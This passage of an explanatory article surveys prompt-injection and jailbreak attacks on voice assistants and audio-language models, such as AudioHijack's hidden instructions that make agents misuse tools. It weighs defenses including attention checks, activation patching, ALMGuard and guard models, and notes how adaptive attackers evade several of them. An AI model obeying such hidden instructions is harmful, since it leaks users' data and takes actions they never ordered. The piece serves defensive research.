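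Carlini and colleagues suggest that audio challenges may be worthwhile for commands that are damaging or hard to undo. A notification may be enough for other commands. For example, Amazon emails customers about their orders, so they can cancel one they did not place. But an email may be too late if the command unlocked a door, because a burglar could enter before it arrives.

Asking for confirmation less often also leaves more unprotected actions for an attacker to choose from. In the Echo tests, Alexa moved a calendar event without asking. Sugawara and colleagues unlocked a Tesla by voice without a PIN, using an unofficial app that connected the car to the assistant.

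Turning off risky features by default avoids some of this trade-off. People who never unlock their doors by voice face no extra questions. If the setting can be changed only in the app, an attacker cannot enable the feature by speaking to Alexa.

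## Defending assistants built on audio-language models

Several defenses described so far need a transcript of the command, which an assistant built on an audio-language model may not produce. The user may also give such a model typed instructions along with the sound.

### What changes when the model takes sound directly

Without a transcript, a defense can't alter the recording and check whether the text changes. Comparing the model's replies instead is unreliable because these models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same recording can produce a different reply each time.

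The model also does not reliably separate instructions from other sound. If a user asks it to summarize a meeting or identify a song, an instruction hidden in the recording can influence the model as if the user had given it. Many of these models can call tools (outside services such as web search or email), so one hidden instruction could make the model look up the user's calendar and email it to a stranger.

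According to *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026), most defenses for these models target jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get harmful content that the model would normally refuse to produce. The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user, whereas a hidden command comes from someone else and its content may be harmless. "Email my calendar to this address" is a normal request when it comes from the owner, so training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to refuse this one when it comes from an attacker.

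### How well the injection attack worked

Chen and colleagues tested hidden commands on 13 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their attack, AudioHijack, alters a clip of speech, music or other sound so that the model includes the attacker's words in its reply and then acts on them. The alterations resemble natural echo. The attacker controls only the clip and does not know what the user will ask, but needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one.

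The team tried six kinds of misbehavior, including refusing to help the user and misusing tools, and tested each clip with 100 user instructions that it had not used to create the clip. The attack succeeded least often on SpeechGPT, at 15 to 42% of the time. SpeechGPT represents sound with only 1,000 codes, while two similar models use more than 16,000. The researchers think having fewer codes leaves an attacker less room to make fine adjustments. A coarser representation might therefore offer some protection, but it would probably also lose details that the model needs.

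They then sent clips to three commercial voice agents, choosing 50 for each misbehavior that had already worked on a model running on their own computers:

| Agent | Success across the six misbehaviors | Success at misusing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | 53–98% | 58% |
| Mistral Voxtral Mini | 52–97% | 65% |
| Mistral Voxtral Small | 14–65% | 41% |

These figures measure how often a working attack carried over to the commercial version, so the success rate for untested clips would be lower. For Voxtral Small, the researchers used clips made for Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio component but a different language model. The attack still worked fairly often, so keeping a model's weights private may not be enough to protect it if its developer publishes a closely related model.

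The researchers defined the tools themselves and sent the clips as files. They did not test phones or smart speakers, or play the sounds through the air.

### Five defenses against the injection attack

Chen and colleagues found no defense designed for this attack, so they adapted four existing ideas and developed a fifth defense, the attention check, themselves. These are the results against naive attackers:

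| Defense | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Gives the model examples of hidden instructions and tells it to ignore them | Attack success fell by less than 7 percentage points for most misbehaviors |
| Self-check | Asks the model whether its reply fits the user's instruction | Caught 28% of attacks, with a 4% false alarm rate |
| Masking | Hides part of the sound and measures how the model's predictions change | AUC of 71–85%, EER of 21–36% |
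| WaveGuard's alterations | Compares the model's predictions before and after altering the audio | AUC below 60% |
| Attention check | Measures how much the model relies on the clip rather than the user's instruction | 98% precision, 93% recall |

The self-check worked better when the misbehavior was obviously malicious. It almost never detected attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim that it could not hear, since both can look like ordinary replies. At its false alarm rate, a household that gives 20 commands a day would have almost one reply wrongly flagged daily.

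WaveGuard did much worse here than on speech recognizers, but it normally compares transcripts, and in this test the researchers had to compare the model's next-word probabilities instead. They suspect that these probabilities are too unstable and that the alterations fail to remove echo-like changes. They did not try mel-spectrogram inversion, one of the two alterations that were hardest to evade in WaveGuard's own tests.

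The attention check uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input influences each word the model produces. AudioHijack works by drawing attention to the altered clip and away from the user's instruction. The check subtracts the attention on the instruction from the attention on the clip throughout the model, and a simple classifier uses these differences to separate attacks from normal use.

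This detector was the only defense the team tested against an adaptive attacker. They made attack clips that drew less attention, which reduced the attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points. Against these clips, the detector's precision fell to 90% and its recall to 69%. If half of the test recordings were attacks, its false alarm rate rose from about 2% to 8%.

Suppose the original attack works 90% of the time and the adapted version 80%, and that detection does not depend on whether an attack works. The share of attacks that succeed without being caught is then

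original: 0.90 × 0.07 ≈ 6%

adapted: 0.80 × 0.31 ≈ 25%

An attacker who optimized directly against the detector, as Tramèr and colleagues recommend, would probably do better. The researchers only weakened the part of their attack that draws the model's attention. Direct optimization looks feasible because the attack already calculates gradients through that attention.

The detector also has to identify which part of the input is the user's instruction. That is easy if the user types a question about an uploaded file. In a living room, one microphone records the owner's voice and the hidden command together, so the detector would first have to separate them.

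### Replacing suspicious activations (SPIRIT)

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) also works inside the model, but is designed to correct the model's calculations instead of raising an alarm. A neural network processes sound through many simple units called neurons, and each neuron's output is called its activation. The researchers suspected that adversarial audio works mainly through a small share of neurons that are especially sensitive to noise.

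One defense ranks neurons by the average difference between their activations for an altered recording and for the clean original. It then takes the most sensitive neurons, from 0.1% to 20% of the total, and either replaces their activations with those from the clean recording (patching), sets them to zero, or adds a constant.

The tests covered only requests for harmful content. Without a defense, adversarial audio jailbroke Qwen2-Audio in 79% of attempts. Patching worked best, stopping up to 99% of attacks. Patching 5% of the neurons in the language model left the quality of ordinary replies almost unchanged, moving it from 6.77 to 6.80 on a 10-point scale. The word error rate on clear speech rose from 2.64% to 3.15%.

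When the researchers measured how many attacks the defense stopped, they gave it the clean recording, which a real assistant would not have. They propose estimating the clean activations with a noise-reduction program instead, and they used this program when they measured reply quality and word error rate. The safety and quality figures therefore come from different versions of the defense.

Noise reduction alone stopped 99.2% of the same attacks, which suggests that the attacks were fragile, but it lowered reply quality to 6.28. Djanibekov and colleagues call their attacker highly capable because it had full access to the model, but it optimized its recordings against the undefended model. An adaptive attacker could instead optimize against the model with noise reduction and patching in place. The defense also requires running the model about three times, which would slow every reply.

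*AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that does not need a clean recording. The team found that a jailbroken model's middle layers often still contain signs that a request is harmful, even though the model answers it. When the system detects these signs, it switches on small added components that make the model refuse. Across six models, the average share of unsafe replies fell from 17.9% to 0.4%. But because the system looks for harmful intent, it would probably miss an ordinary request from the wrong person.

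### Adding a protective signal (ALMGuard)

Attackers can make a model misbehave by slightly changing a recording, and defenders might use a similar change to make the model refuse harmful requests. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds the same optimized signal to every recording before the model processes it. The signal makes the model more likely to answer harmful requests with "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request."

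A signal spread over all frequencies also disrupted ordinary speech, raising the WER of Qwen2-Audio from 6.85% to 26.85%. The researchers therefore gave each of 128 frequency bands a score:

score = effect on refusals / effect on speech recognition

They measured both effects with gradients and usually kept only the 48 bands with the highest scores. This brought the WER down to 8.70%.

The team tested ALMGuard on four models and six jailbreaks, again using only harmful requests. Three of the jailbreaks alter the sound, and the other three rely on persuasive wording or misleading examples. The researchers also tried three simple ways of cleaning the input. This table averages their results for each kind of jailbreak:

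| Defense | Success of altered sound | Success of wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% |
| Added random noise | 18% | 33% |
| Smoothing | 25% | 32% |
| Resampling | 25% | 32% |
| ALMGuard | 5% | 24% |

Cleaning the audio cut the success rate of attacks that alter the sound by half or more, but it had almost no effect on jailbreaks that rely on wording. This suggests it would work poorly against inaudible commands, which also reach the model as fairly clear speech.

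ALMGuard did much worse against an adaptive attacker. On the model LLaMA-Omni, one of the altered-sound attacks succeeded 78% of the time without a defense and 3% of the time against ALMGuard. When the attacker included ALMGuard's protective signal in the optimization, success rose to about two thirds. Jin and colleagues call this strong robustness because adaptive attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against every other defense they tested. But an attacker who knows the signal does only somewhat worse than with no defense. When the attacker included smoothing, one of the other defenses, in the optimization, the attack succeeded more often than it had without a defense, perhaps because the added difficulty produced a sturdier attack.

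A manufacturer could keep the signal secret or change it regularly, though the paper reports no test of either. Neither would solve the problem of hidden commands, because the signal encourages the model to refuse harmful requests, and a command such as "open the garage" looks harmless.

### Guard models and safety training

Some developers use a second model, called a guard, to check each request before it reaches the main one. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* describes a guard that examines speech, other sounds and text together. This might help because attackers can mix harmful speech with other voices or background sound. In the paper's tests, such mixtures succeeded 66% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety features on. The guard judges whether content is harmful but does not check who is speaking. *Audio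 Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) adds that guards slow down the assistant and remain vulnerable to altered audio.

Developers can also retrain the model itself to be safer. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) does this for harmful questions asked in plain speech, but acknowledges that adversarial audio may still be a risk. Methods made for text models do not always work with audio. *SARSteer* reports that one such method, which pushes a model's activations toward refusal, fails when the input is audio.

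### Separating the user from other voices

A more direct defense against hidden commands is to make the model respond only to its user. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of security risks in voice agents, describes two methods. One trains a model to understand its user while withholding responses about bystanders. The other detects whether someone is talking to the device or to another person. According to the survey, neither method verifies who is speaking or whether that person may order an action. For example, a hidden command that begins "Hey assistant" would sound addressed to the device.

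*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) proposes a defense against hidden commands played quietly while the user is talking. The software separates the overlapping voices, then checks whether they belong to the same person. It can remove a second speaker's words before the agent acts on them. According to the paper, the method is less reliable when there is a lot of background speech, or when the attacker uses a recording or a good imitation of the user's voice.

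In principle, this could also catch an inaudible command, because the microphone turns the ultrasound into a second voice. It should be much less useful against AudioHijack or VRIFLE, whose altered sounds don't have to contain one.

The assistant can also check what the model is about to do. The survey describes Task Shield, which tests whether each tool call serves the user's stated goal. If the user asked for the name of a song, sending an email would fail the test. This works best when the user types the request, because an attacker may be able to change a goal that comes from the same recording as the attack. Asking the user to approve the action would help in either case. In one of the AudioHijack tests, Voxtral Mini often asked for confirmation before sending an email, and the attack's success rate fell to 59%.

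### Which earlier defenses still work

Defenses that act before the model should work as they did before, because they do not depend on what happens to the recording afterward:

| Defense | Needs a transcript? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone covers and filters | No | Nothing |
| LipRead, EarArray, NormDetect, MicGuard | No | Nothing |
| Void, ArrayID, VAuth | No | They may block recordings that the user wants the model to hear |
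| Dompteur, AudioPure | No | The model may need retraining on the cleaned sound |
| Temporal dependency, WaveGuard | Yes | They need a separate recognizer or another measure |

Blocking ultrasound remains worthwhile because ultrasound can carry prompts to these models too. Ling and colleagues tested two models that take sound directly, using an ordinary loudspeaker to play jailbreaks rather than device commands as near-ultrasound 1 m from an iPhone 14 Pro. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model never refused, GLM-4-Voice scored 0.98 and Qwen-Omni-Turbo 0.58. In a separate test, 32 listeners could not reliably tell background sound with the hidden signal from the same sound without it.

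The researchers consider the NUIT team's detector unreliable because some devices filter out the near-ultrasound it needs. Checking the content of a request would not expose an ordinary command sent this way, because the content does not reveal how the request arrived.

Dompteur may protect less well against AudioHijack than against older attacks. The Dompteur researchers had shown that a filter could remove alterations hidden beneath louder sounds, so Chen and colleagues avoided hiding theirs that way.

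A manufacturer could use the methods that need text by running a separate recognizer alongside the model. But an attack built for the audio-language model might leave the recognizer's transcript unchanged, so comparing two versions of that transcript would miss it. Comparing the transcript with the model's actions may be more useful. If the transcript contains only a question about the weather and the model tries to send an email, something is wrong. This check would not catch an inaudible command, which would appear in the transcript as ordinary speech. An attacker might also fool the recognizer and the model at once, especially since many audio-language models use part of Whisper to process sound.

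Microphone-based defenses also do nothing when the sound arrives as a file. If a user uploads a song or links to a video, there is no ultrasound to block and no speaker in the room to check. A liveness check doesn't help either, because the user already knows the sound is a recording.
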